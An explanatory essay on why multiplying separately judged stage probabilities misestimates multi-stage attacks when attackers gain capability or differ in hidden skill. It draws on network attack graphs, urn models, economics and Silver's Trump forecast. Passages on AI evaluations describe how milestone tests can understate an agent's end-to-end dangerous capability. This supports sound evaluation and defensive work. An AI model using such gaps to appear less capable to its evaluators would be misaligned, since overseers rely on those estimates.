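# Multiplying stage probabilities when an attacker's capability grows between stages

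## Stage probabilities, conditional probabilities and attacker capability

Many attacks on computer networks happen in stages, and each stage has to succeed before the next can begin. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) describes a typical one. An attacker uses a flaw in a file-transfer program to overwrite the file that lists which outside computers may log in to a victim's machine. The attacker, now on the list, logs in remotely and then launches an exploit against another machine from the captured one. How likely is it that all three stages succeed?

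The usual method is to give each stage a probability and multiply. In an invented example, an analyst puts the overwritten file at 50%, the login at 40% and the last exploit at 30%, so the whole attack comes out at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. Forecasters do the same with elections and AI catastrophes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a misleadingly low probability by listing many stages and multiplying moderate numbers, though people dispute whether it is a fallacy. The multiplied probability often goes into a larger calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of how often someone sets off a sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence occurs, and the harm that follows. If the estimate for the whole sequence is a third of what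 it should be, the calculated risk will be too.

It is unclear whether the 40% probability of logging in applies to an attacker who has already overwritten the file. Such an attacker would almost certainly succeed, while one who has not overwritten it would have almost no chance of logging in this way.

Write A, B and C for success at the three stages. The chain rule of probability is then:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

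The left side is the end-to-end probability, the probability that every stage succeeds. Each factor on the right after the first is the conditional probability that a stage succeeds given that all earlier stages have succeeded. The rule follows from the definition of P(B given A) as P(A and B) divided by P(A). If we write the factors as fractions, everything cancels except P(A and B and C). The rule assumes nothing about independence or causation, only that the earlier stages can all succeed. Errors therefore come from putting other numbers into the rule, not from multiplying.

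### Two probabilities for the same stage

The separately judged probability for stage 3 is how often an attacker with the tools and access of the first day would pass stage 3 if placed directly at that stage. The chain rule instead uses the conditional probability, which is how often attackers who have passed stages 1 and 2 go on to pass stage 3. Multiplying the separately judged probabilities gives the independent product, which equals the end-to-end probability only if the two kinds of probability agree at every stage or their differences happen to cancel.

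In another example from Ammann and colleagues, two machines sit behind a firewall, and an intrusion detection system watches the traffic that crosses it. A remote login from outside triggers an alert, but a login from one inside machine to the other does not. An attacker attempting the same stage, reaching the last machine, therefore has to get past the alarm when starting from outside but not when already holding the neighbouring machine.

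This problem arises in tests of AI systems. To estimate whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task that it almost never completes in full, Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided the task into milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that this milestone method makes estimates less noisy but also biases them, and that it can understate what the agent can do from start to finish. The method relies on what Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call the "transport assumption", which is that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states an agent reaches by itself. They note that this assumption, which the milestone tests do not check, can fail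 when the prepared states differ from the real ones, when attempts share a hidden cause, or when the agent improves as it goes.

Capability growth occurs when completing a stage causes an attacker to gain resources, access or skill. Success at several stages may also have a shared hidden cause, such as hidden skill, a fixed but unknown strength that early successes reveal but do not increase. Both push the conditional probability above the separately judged one, and they can look identical in a table of past attacks. To tell them apart, suppose someone else completes stage 1 and gives the attacker everything it yields. If it yields a stolen password, the attacker is now stronger at stage 2. If success at stage 1 would only have shown that the attacker was skilled, the chance of success at stage 2 stays the same. The distinction makes no difference to the chain rule, since both effects belong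 in the conditional probability. It matters a great deal to a defender, who can change the password but not the attacker's skill.

### Correlation between stages

We can discuss correlation between stages only if each stage has its own probability. In a strict sequence, an attacker can pass stage 3 only after passing stages 1 and 2, so the unconditional probability of passing stage 3 is already the end-to-end probability. From here on, A, B and C therefore mean that a given attacker would pass stages 1, 2 and 3, respectively, if placed directly at that stage.

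If success at stage 1 (A) and success at stage 2 (B) are positively correlated, P(B given A) is greater than P(B). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) greater than P(A) × P(B). For example, if each stage has a 0.4 probability of success and both succeed with probability 0.2, the product of 0.16 is too low, and success at stage 1 raises the probability of success at stage 2 from 0.4 to 0.5.

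Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case in which the attacker passes every stage if a single hidden fact is true and fails every stage otherwise. Suppose the fact is true with probability r. Testing either of two stages on fresh attackers then gives a pass probability of r. Multiplying the two results as if the stages were independent gives r², but the end-to-end probability is r. If r is one in ten, the estimate is ten times too low, even though both measurements are correct. Each further stage of this kind makes the estimate another ten times too low.

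It would be natural to conclude that with three stages one need only check each pair for positive correlation. That is wrong. Imagine ten equally likely attackers, six of whom carry tools for exactly two of the three stages, while the other four carry none that work:

| Attackers out of ten | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| 2 | fail | pass | pass |
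| 4 | fail | fail | fail |

Each of the three stages has probability 0.4. An attacker passes any given pair of stages with probability 0.2, above the 0.16 that independence would give, so every pair is positively correlated. The independent product is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, but no attacker passes all three stages, so the true end-to-end probability is zero. Passing stage 1 makes passing stage 2 more likely, but passing both proves that the attacker lacks the tool for stage 3. The same single-stage and pairwise probabilities also fit a population in which two attackers in ten pass all three stages, which makes the end-to-end probability 0.2. Pairwise correlations alone therefore do not determine whether the product is too high or too low.

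If only the three separate values of 0.4 are known, the end-to-end probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. One cautious response is to use the top of such a range. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* for software that decides whether an AI agent may take its next action. They compute an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation that holds whatever the correlations are. They warn that standard methods that assume independence can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains tools together. However, such a bound can be very loose. For the ten attackers in the table, it would be 0.4, while the true probability is zero.

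If success at all the earlier stages together never lowers the chance of the next stage, the end-to-end probability is at least as large as the independent product. In symbols, the condition is that P(B given A) is at least P(B), and P(C given A and B) is at least P(C). Replacing each conditional probability in the chain rule with the separately judged one, which is no larger, cannot raise the result. Checking stages only in pairs does not guarantee the direction of the error. The table violates the condition at stage 3, where the chance falls from 0.4 to zero.

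The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If success at stage 1 doubles the chance at stage 2, and success at both cuts the chance at stage 3 by a tenth, the true figure is still 1.8 times the product. But such drops do occur, and they can be large. An attacker who is noticed at stage 1 may find the passwords changed by stage 2. An early success may also be a warning shot, a visible and limited attack that leads people to strengthen their defences. The calculation therefore depends on how defenders respond as well as on how much the attacker gains at each stage.

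Using the product as an upper bound on risk requires the opposite condition, which is demanding. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require that after every complete history, including whatever the agent remembers, the chance of the next success be no higher than the one measured in the test. Capping the average is not enough. In their hidden-fact example, the average success rate at each stage was exactly r, yet the risk still exceeded the product.

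### Attack trees and the attacker's state

Security analysts have a standard diagram for this kind of reasoning, the attack tree, described in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999). The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. In one of Schneier's examples, the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have installed it badly beforehand. These are OR branches, because any one of them is enough. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which is an AND branch because the attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination. The analyst assigns values, such as costs or probabilities, to the steps at the bottom of the tree and works upwards.

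*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives a formal version of the calculation. In its example, a thief can get a PIN code by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by a cryptographic attack whose two steps have probabilities 0.95 and 0.01. The AND branch multiplies the step probabilities, which gives 0.0095 for the cryptographic attack. To find the most likely attack, the OR branch takes the larger probability, 0.07. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one route works is the sum of the two routes' probabilities minus the probability that both work, or about 0.079. The paper also covers a sequential AND branch, whose parts must succeed in a set order, but each basic step still keeps the single value that the analyst gave it at the start. The order limits what the attacker can do next but does not increase the attacker's capability.

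Schneier accounts for differences in attackers' skill, access, money and willingness to take risks, which determine which parts of the tree a defender has to worry about. But the analyst sets these traits before the attack begins, so if a burglar finds $50,000 halfway through the job, the tree does not reflect the extra money.

The alternative is to pass an attacker state, a record of what the attacker has at that point, from stage to stage. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), which predates Schneier's article, Phillips and Swiler proposed a graph in which each node is a state of the attack. Each node records which machines the attacker has reached, with what level of access, and what the attacker has changed so far. The analysis starts from a profile of the attacker's abilities and equipment. When the attacker gains something during the attack, such as a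 program that captures network traffic, the new capability overwrites the relevant part of the profile at that node. The probability of each further step depends on the updated profile.

In their worked example, the attacker wants an ordinary user's access to a machine M, and begins with a start-up disc and physical access to another machine, B. The disc gives the attacker full control of B and so opens the accounts of B's users. Some of those users may log in to M without further checks, so the last step has probability 1. An attacker standing in front of M with the original profile could not take that step.

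Models that track the attacker's state still multiply probabilities. Phillips and Swiler find the most likely attack path by multiplying the probabilities along each path, if the successes can be assumed independent. That assumption is easier to defend when the model includes the attacker's state, because the steps need to be independent only once the state is known. Such a model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends Markov chains for linking the stages of processes that contain AI components. The steps are still dependent if the recorded state omits something that affects several of them, such as an attacker's unknown skill level. Phillips and Swiler describe a related difficulty with attacks that need two user accounts.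 Getting one account is highly correlated with getting the other, so they suggest treating the pair as a single event.

Modelling detailed states also takes a lot of computation. Ammann and colleagues cite an earlier tool that took two hours on a network of five machines and eight exploits, and produced a graph of 5,948 states. They shrink the problem by assuming that nothing an attacker does interferes with anything else the attacker could do, an assumption known as monotonicity. The same example then needs at most 229 nodes. According to *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), the assumption is reasonable in most cases, though not all. It fits stolen access well but detection badly, and Ammann and colleagues say that they do not model an attacker who gets caught. An analyst who relies on monotonicity therefore includes the attacker's gains but omits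 detection, the main thing that could offset them.

The state should also include what the attacker keeps after a failure. The product of stage probabilities describes one uninterrupted run, but real attackers try again. Suppose each of k stages has the same small success probability p, and the attacker gets a large number B of attempts, each at a single stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the chance of finishing is roughly B × pᵏ if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. If the attacker keeps every stage already passed, the chance is roughly (B × p)ᵏ divided by k factorial, which grows far faster with the number of attempts. They apply both rules to a published test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Under their assumptions, these results support 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most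 1% for up to 185 attempts if each failure wipes out all progress, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

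## A worked model of an attacker who gains strength at each stage

How much a product of stage probabilities underestimates the attacker's chance of success depends on how much each success helps the attacker and how long the help lasts. The models below use invented numbers that are easy to check by hand. In each model, an attacker makes one attempt along one route, and failure at any stage ends the attempt.

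### Success that changes the odds of the next stage

Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker with the strength it had on the first day would pass each with probability 0.5. Treating the stages as independent, the probability of passing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or one in sixteen.

In this version of the model, each success doubles the odds of the next one. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and odds of 2 mean a probability of 2/3. The model uses odds because they can keep doubling without the probability reaching 1, whereas doubling a probability of 0.5 already gives 1. Success can also halve the odds of the next stage if it alerts the defenders.

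| Stage | Odds, doubling | Chance | Odds, halving | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 1/2 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.889 | 1/8 | 0.111 |
| All four | | 0.237 | | 0.004 |

The attacker who gains strength succeeds 3.8 times as often as the independent product implies, while the attacker who meets alerted defenders succeeds about one-seventeenth as often as it implies. The second error is larger because a probability of 0.5 can at most double but can fall by any factor.

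If the analyst doesn't know which of the two applies and gives each an even chance, the right figure is the average of the two totals, 0.120. This is nearly twice the independent product of 0.0625, so the two don't cancel out. The low total is so close to zero that it can't lower the average very far.

The starting difficulty matters as well. With the same doubling and halving over four stages, the totals are:

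| Chance at each stage for a first-day attacker | Independent product | Odds double | Odds halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.000002 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.237 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.818 | 0.270 |

Growth in the attacker's capability multiplies the overall probability of success by 26 when each stage is hard, but raises it by only a quarter when each stage is easy, because there is little room left for it to rise. The product of the stage probabilities is therefore least reliable, in relative terms, for the attacks that look least likely to succeed.

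Longer chains make the gap wider. With ten stages at 0.5, the independent product is about 0.001, while an attacker whose odds double after each success has a 0.21 chance of passing all ten. Further stages barely lower that chance, because the attacker is by then almost certain to pass each one. Doubling the odds is a generous assumption. If each success raises the odds by only 20%, the chance of passing four stages is 0.102, which is 1.6 times the independent product.

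The timing of the gain also matters. Suppose only one success in the chain strengthens the attacker, and it doubles the odds of success at every later stage. The overall probability of success is 0.5 × 0.667³ = 0.148 if the gain comes from the first success, but only 0.083 if it comes from the third, because just one stage remains to benefit.

### Stolen credentials that last

In the odds model, every attacker who succeeds at a stage gains the same amount. In a real break-in, the gain may be large or zero, depending on what the attacker finds. The next model therefore has an attacker state that records only whether the attacker holds stolen credentials, such as an administrator's password.

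An attacker passes stage 1 with probability 0.5. An attacker who passes it finds credentials with probability 0.4. The probability of passing each of stages 2 and 3 is 0.3 without the credentials and 0.8 with them. The easiest way to calculate the probability of passing all three stages is to imagine 1,000 attackers and count how many get through.

| Attackers remaining | With credentials | Without | Total |
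|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| After stage 2 | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| After stage 3 | 128 | 27 | 155 |

The end-to-end probability is 0.155. Estimating every stage for an attacker with first-day strength gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, which is too low by a factor of 3.4.

A more careful analyst might average over whether the attacker has the credentials. An attacker who has just passed stage 1 has a 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5 chance of passing a given later stage. Using 0.5 for both later stages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is closer but still too low, even though the average is correct.

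The mistake is at stage 3. Of the 500 attackers who face stage 2, 40% hold credentials. Of the 250 who face stage 3, 160 (64%) do, because most attackers without credentials failed at stage 2. The chance of passing stage 3 is therefore 155/250, or 0.62, and the chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.155.

When a chance varies from one attacker to another, the average of its square exceeds the square of its average by the variance. Here the average of the squares is 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.31, the square of the average is 0.25, and the variance is 0.06. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance of passing stage 1 gives a true total of 0.155, compared with 0.125 from the averaging method. With four later stages instead of two, the true total would be 0.084, the averaging method would give 0.031, and the first-day numbers would give 0.004.

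The averaging method gives the wrong answer because the same credentials help the attacker at two stages. It would be right if the credentials expired after every stage and the attacker had an independent 40% chance of finding new ones before the next. To avoid the error, an analyst has to keep separate probabilities, after each stage, for the attacker having got this far with credentials and having got this far without them.

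If the defender resets every password between stages 1 and 2, the attacker's overall chance of success drops from 0.155 to 0.045. Resetting them between stages 2 and 3 lowers it only to 0.075, because the attacker has already used the stolen credentials in stage 2. To reach 0.045 by detection alone, the defender would have to catch and expel 71% of the attackers who pass stage 1.

The attackers gain credentials after stage 1, and each attacker's chance of passing a stage stays fixed from then on. The pass rate still rises from 0.5 at stage 2 to 0.62 at stage 3, but only because weaker attackers drop out. Capability growth accounts for the earlier gain, after stage 1.

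### Growth and hidden skill can leave the same record

Even with good records of past attacks, an analyst generally cannot work out how much of a rising pass rate comes from growth in the attacker's capability. The standard demonstration uses an urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya.

An urn starts with one success ball and one failure ball. To attempt a stage, the attacker draws a ball at random and puts it back. After each success, the attacker adds another success ball, which makes the next success more likely. The chance of passing is 1/2 at stage 1, then 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5. Nearly everything cancels when we multiply these chances, so the probability of n successes in a row is 1/(n + 1), or 0.2 for four in a row.

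A population of attackers who never improve can produce the same pass rates as the urn. Suppose each attacker has a fixed success rate p at every stage, and these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker with rate p passes n stages with probability pⁿ. Averaging over the population means integrating pⁿ from 0 to 1, which again gives 1/(n + 1). Half the attackers pass stage 1, two thirds of those pass stage 2, and three quarters of those pass stage 3.

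If an attack ends at its first failure, its record contains only the number of stages passed. The probability of each number is the same under both models, so collecting more records would not help tell the models apart.

A mixed population of attackers who never improve can also produce the same pass rates as the odds-doubling attacker. In one such population, 21% of attackers never fail, 42% succeed half the time at each stage, 28% a quarter of the time and 8% an eighth of the time, with the last 1% weaker still. Among the attackers who reach each stage, the pass rates are 0.5, 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889 in turn, and 0.237 of the original population passes all four.

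Fixed differences in skill cannot produce the pass rates of the attacker whose odds halve at each stage, because they can only push the pass rate up as weaker attackers drop out. If later stages are no harder for a newcomer and the pass rate still falls, something is working against the attackers who get through, such as defenders who have noticed them. A falling pass rate is therefore better evidence of a response to the attackers than a rising pass rate is of growth in their capability.

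With enough records of attackers who try again after failing, we could distinguish the two models. If skill is fixed, success then failure has probability 1/6, and so does failure then success, because the order doesn't matter. In the urn model, success then failure also has probability 1/6, but failure then success has probability 1/4, because a failure adds no ball and leaves the next chance of success at 1/2. If a failure instead adds a failure ball, as it might when failing alerts the defenders, the probability of failure then success falls to 1/6 and the models become identical again.

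Economists study the same problem. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, observes that people who have experienced an event such as an accident or a spell of unemployment are more likely to experience it again. The experience may have changed them or their circumstances, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or they may always have differed in ways nobody measured, which is heterogeneity, and the apparent effect of the past is then spurious. Capability growth is a form of state dependence, and hidden skill is a form of heterogeneity. In a footnote, Heckman gives the general form of the urn result. If the same number of balls is added whichever colour is drawn, the sequences match those from fixed success rates with a Beta distribution (a family that includes the even spread used above), and no amount of data on individual histories can separate the two explanations.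 If the number depends on the colour drawn, such data can separate them.

The answer matters for policy in the unemployment example. The economist Phelps had argued that short-term measures against unemployment also lower it in the long run, because people who stay in work keep gaining experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed instead that people simply differ in how prone they are to unemployment, and in their model the same measures have no lasting effect.

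Heckman's own data covered married women's employment. Among 198 women aged 45 to 59, about 80% worked in all three years studied or in none. The estimated effect of recent work on current work was 1.46 (in the statistical model's units) when the model ignored unmeasured differences between the women, and 0.136, less than a tenth as large, when it allowed for them. For women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found no good evidence of any effect. The factor of ten can't safely be applied to cyberattacks, but the result shows that a strong pattern of success following success can be mostly due to selection.

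Heckman describes another urn whose contents change over time for reasons unrelated to the draws. The equivalent for an attacker would be someone else releasing a better hacking tool between stages 2 and 3, which would raise the chances of success at later stages independently of the earlier successes. Heckman found that unmeasured influences on women's employment behaved roughly this way, persisting from year to year but fading. Economists continued to dispute how much each explanation contributed. According to *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models*, Hyslop found in 1999 that fixed differences appeared much less important once the analysis allowed for influences that persist but fade.

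Heckman's method assumes that past outcomes do not affect the unmeasured influences, a weakness that also matters for attacks. If an attacker obtains a map of the network in stage 1 and no log records it, this kind of analysis could attribute the map's effect to the attacker's skill.

An analyst who only wants the end-to-end probability does not need to model why the stages are dependent. For some multi-stage problems, Perrier recommends copulas, which are functions that join separately estimated distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen amount of dependence. With the right amount, a copula could reproduce the credentials model's 0.155. But it would not represent passwords, so the analyst could not use it to estimate the effect of resetting them.

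### The same ambiguity in tests of AI agents

The evaluation organisation METR plots how often an AI agent completes a task against the time a skilled person needs for it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has succeeded so far always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human working time. This is equivalent to multiplying independent success probabilities across many very short stages. On this model, an agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as to complete six 10-minute tasks without failing any, and the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time.

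Later analyses using more flexible curves suggested that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord accepted this view in 2026. An agent with a falling hazard rate would resemble the attacker who gets stronger with each success. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves cannot establish that the hazard rate falls within a task. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard rate, can produce the same curve, because tasks that have gone longer without failure are more likely to be easy ones. Zhao simulated such a mixture, fitted one of the usual curves to it, and got a shape parameter of 0.53, where 1 means a constant hazard rate and lower values mean a falling one.

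Zhao learns more from repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard rate is constant within every task, completing a one-hour task twice should be as likely as completing a two-hour task once, even if some tasks are far harder than others. If the rate falls within tasks, completing the two-hour task should be more likely. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the comparison was evidence against a falling hazard rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

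These results rest on assumptions that we can't check with the data, including that runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it. Zhao concludes that researchers have to observe the same task at several lengths.

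### An experiment that could separate growth from skill

The equivalent for attacks is to place attackers directly at a late stage and control what they bring with them. If a researcher does this at stage 4, the urn model and the fixed-skill model give different predictions, even though they agreed on every record of a completed attack.

| Attackers placed at stage 4 | Chance if gains are real | Chance if skill is fixed |
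|---|---|---|
| Newcomers with nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Newcomers given what three successes yield | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Attackers who passed three stages and keep their gains | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Attackers who passed three stages and lose their gains | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two groups of newcomers must be comparable, which in practice means assigning the gains at random. The difference between the groups then measures growth. If their chances of success are as far apart as 0.5 and 0.8, about 40 attackers in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both effects are present, attackers who earned their gains will do better than newcomers who were given them. Some of that extra success may also be growth, because experience is hard to hand over.

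With AI systems, researchers can get around part of this problem by editing the record of earlier work that a model sees. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this method to study mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Models became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

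Even with an error-free history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history. Since only the history differed, the earlier errors must have caused the additional ones. Length had almost no effect on very large models that answered directly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Those errors did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

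This is state dependence in the harmful direction, and it does not measure how much attackers gain from success. The study's design can still be applied to attackers. Sinha and colleagues compared different histories at the same late turn, so they could separate the effect of earlier outcomes from the effect of being far into a task. They also found that removing the earlier turns from a model's view reduced the problem, as expected if the history was the cause.

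The best defense also depends on whether attackers gain strength from each success or have fixed skill. In the urn model, a defender who lets attackers through but denies them what each success yields cuts the probability of passing all four stages from 0.2 to 0.0625. In the fixed-skill model, the same measures leave it at 0.2, so money spent on changing passwords or isolating machines from one another would be better spent on making the stages themselves harder. Blocking stage 1 outright works in both models because it stops the attack before anyone can gain from it.

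### What growth cannot do

Capability gained by completing stages cannot help the attacker pass the first one. The end-to-end probability is the chance of passing stage 1 multiplied by numbers no larger than 1, so it cannot exceed that chance, which is 0.5 in the four-stage example, however strong the attacker becomes afterwards. Growth can therefore raise the end-to-end probability above the independent product by a factor of at most 1 divided by the product of the later stages' probabilities without growth. That factor is 8 for four stages at 0.5 and about 11 in the credentials model.

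The same argument applies at every other stage, so the total cannot exceed the conditional chance of any single stage. A hard stage therefore keeps the total low if the attacker's gains do not make it easier. Suppose three stages have a first-day chance of 0.5 and one has a chance of 0.02, perhaps because it requires getting into a locked room. Each success doubles the odds of success at later stages, except where noted in the table.

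| Where the hard stage comes | End-to-end probability |
|---|---|
| Anywhere, with no growth at all | 0.0025 |
| Last, and the gains do not help with it | 0.005 |
| First | 0.009 |
| Last, and the gains help with it too | 0.037 |

If stolen passwords do not open the locked room, the attacker's growth only doubles the total probability of success. If an earlier stage gives the attacker the key, the chance at the last stage rises from 0.02 to 0.14, and the total is 15 times the product calculated as if the stages were independent. Gains that help only with the easy stages make little difference, so an analyst who has found the hardest stage should ask whether anything the attacker picks up on the way would make it easier.

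The first-stage ceiling applies to one attempt along one route. If each attempt has a 0.02 chance of passing stage 1, ten independent attempts raise the ceiling to 0.18, and an attacker with many copies could make many attempts. A second route that avoids stage 1 has its own ceiling.

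## Nate Silver's six stages and the origin of the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Trump was leading the polls in a field that began with 17 candidates. Silver's article, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", described six stages Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), the winnowing, delegate accumulation, and the endgame, when party leaders might try to block the nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

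By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Prediction markets, where the price of a bet on an outcome serves as an estimate of its probability, put his chance of winning the nomination at about 75%. Silver's numbers for the last two stages implied at most 25%. Trump won the nomination that summer.

### Yudkowsky's three complaints

Yudkowsky used Silver's six-stage forecast in a 2016 Facebook post to illustrate the multiple-stage fallacy. He mainly objected that people multiply probabilities they judged separately instead of conditional ones. He guessed that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, not a Trump who had already won the early stages. Even a forecaster who knows that the probabilities should be conditional may adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than living through it.

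An experiment by Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), reported in *Updating*, supports this last point. They asked Princeton undergraduates about swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group saw whether Bill Clinton had won a first state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second. Their estimates averaged 0.64. Another group only supposed the first result and averaged 0.53, hardly more than the 0.51 from people who heard nothing about a first state. The two results actually matched in 60% of the pairs. However, each group had only 20 people. In two similar experiments with cards, supposing made the estimates less accurate but didn't change their average.

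Yudkowsky's second complaint was that people overlook alternative routes to the outcome that skip some of the listed stages. He didn't think this mattered much to Silver's forecast. The Arbital article says it did, because Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. This can also be treated as a mistake about conditional probability. A candidate who arrives at the convention with a majority of the delegates is almost certain to be nominated, so the last two stages were nearly a single event, and counting each at 50% roughly halves the estimate.

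Trump could also win the nomination at a contested convention, without a majority at the start. Silver worked through the odds of this in April 2016, in a passage reprinted by Political Wire (2016). Bettors gave Trump a 56% chance of the nomination and put the chance of a convention with several ballots at 63%. Even if Trump won every time one ballot was enough, that would account for only 37 of the 56 percentage points. The other 19 had to come from contested conventions, so bettors were giving him about a 30% chance of winning one (0.19 divided by 0.63). Silver thought this was probably too high.

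The third complaint is that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can push the probability of anything towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list. Yudkowsky noted that the market price in March implied something like 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support it. The problem gets worse with more stages. If an outcome with a 75% chance is split into ten stages, each needs a probability of about 97%, and a forecaster who never goes above 90% for any stage will give the outcome at most a 35% chance.

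In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Peter Bruce called Silver's choice of six stages arbitrary. A seventh stage at 50% would have cut the forecast to 0.8%.

### Was 2% too low?

The computer scientist Bill Gasarch pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Math lessons from the Donald Trump Nomination (non-political)* (2016) that a 2% forecast is not refuted when the event happens, and that most other people had given Trump an even lower chance. He also noted that the obstacles Silver described did appear, since Trump had a poor organisation for controlling delegates and the party did try to stop him.

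The Arbital article accepts that a low starting forecast may have been reasonable. It objects to the claim that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have at best a 50% chance at each of the other two. Keeping Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and using the market's 75% for the last two together raises the total from 1.6% to only 4.7% (0.0625 × 0.75), which is still a long shot. A forecaster could even accept the 75% and keep the original total by lowering each of the first four stages from 50% to about 38%.

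The comparison of 75% with 25% also needs some care, because a conditional probability judged in August averages over all the ways Trump might have passed four stages, while the market price reflected the one way that happened. If 25% had been the right average, a well-calibrated price could still have reached 75% in up to a third of those cases. The price was also unstable. *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016) reported a fall from 67% to 44% within a week on PredictIt. Even 44% is well above 25%, so the later stage numbers still look too low, but probably by less than the factor of three that the late-March price suggests.

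Silver's own explanation, reported by Morris (2016) in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, was that the early forecasts were "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which left too little data to build such a model. In MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver judged that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.

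In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) also argued that every candidate had to keep attention, withstand scrutiny and collect delegates, so the same reasoning would give each of the 17 about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to only about 34%, although one of the candidates had to win. This is a good argument against applying the method to everyone, but it doesn't show that 2% was wrong for Trump, since the other 16 could have shared the remaining 98%.

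### What four successes should have told a forecaster

Suppose Trump had the same unknown chance of passing each stage, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, as in the previous section's fixed-skill model.

| Stage | Silver's number | Chance after passing all earlier stages, if skill is fixed but unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heightened scrutiny | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 1/2 | 3/4 |
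| Winnowing | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Delegate accumulation | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Endgame | 1/2 | 6/7 |
| Last two together | 25% | 71% |
| All six | 1.6% | 14.3% |

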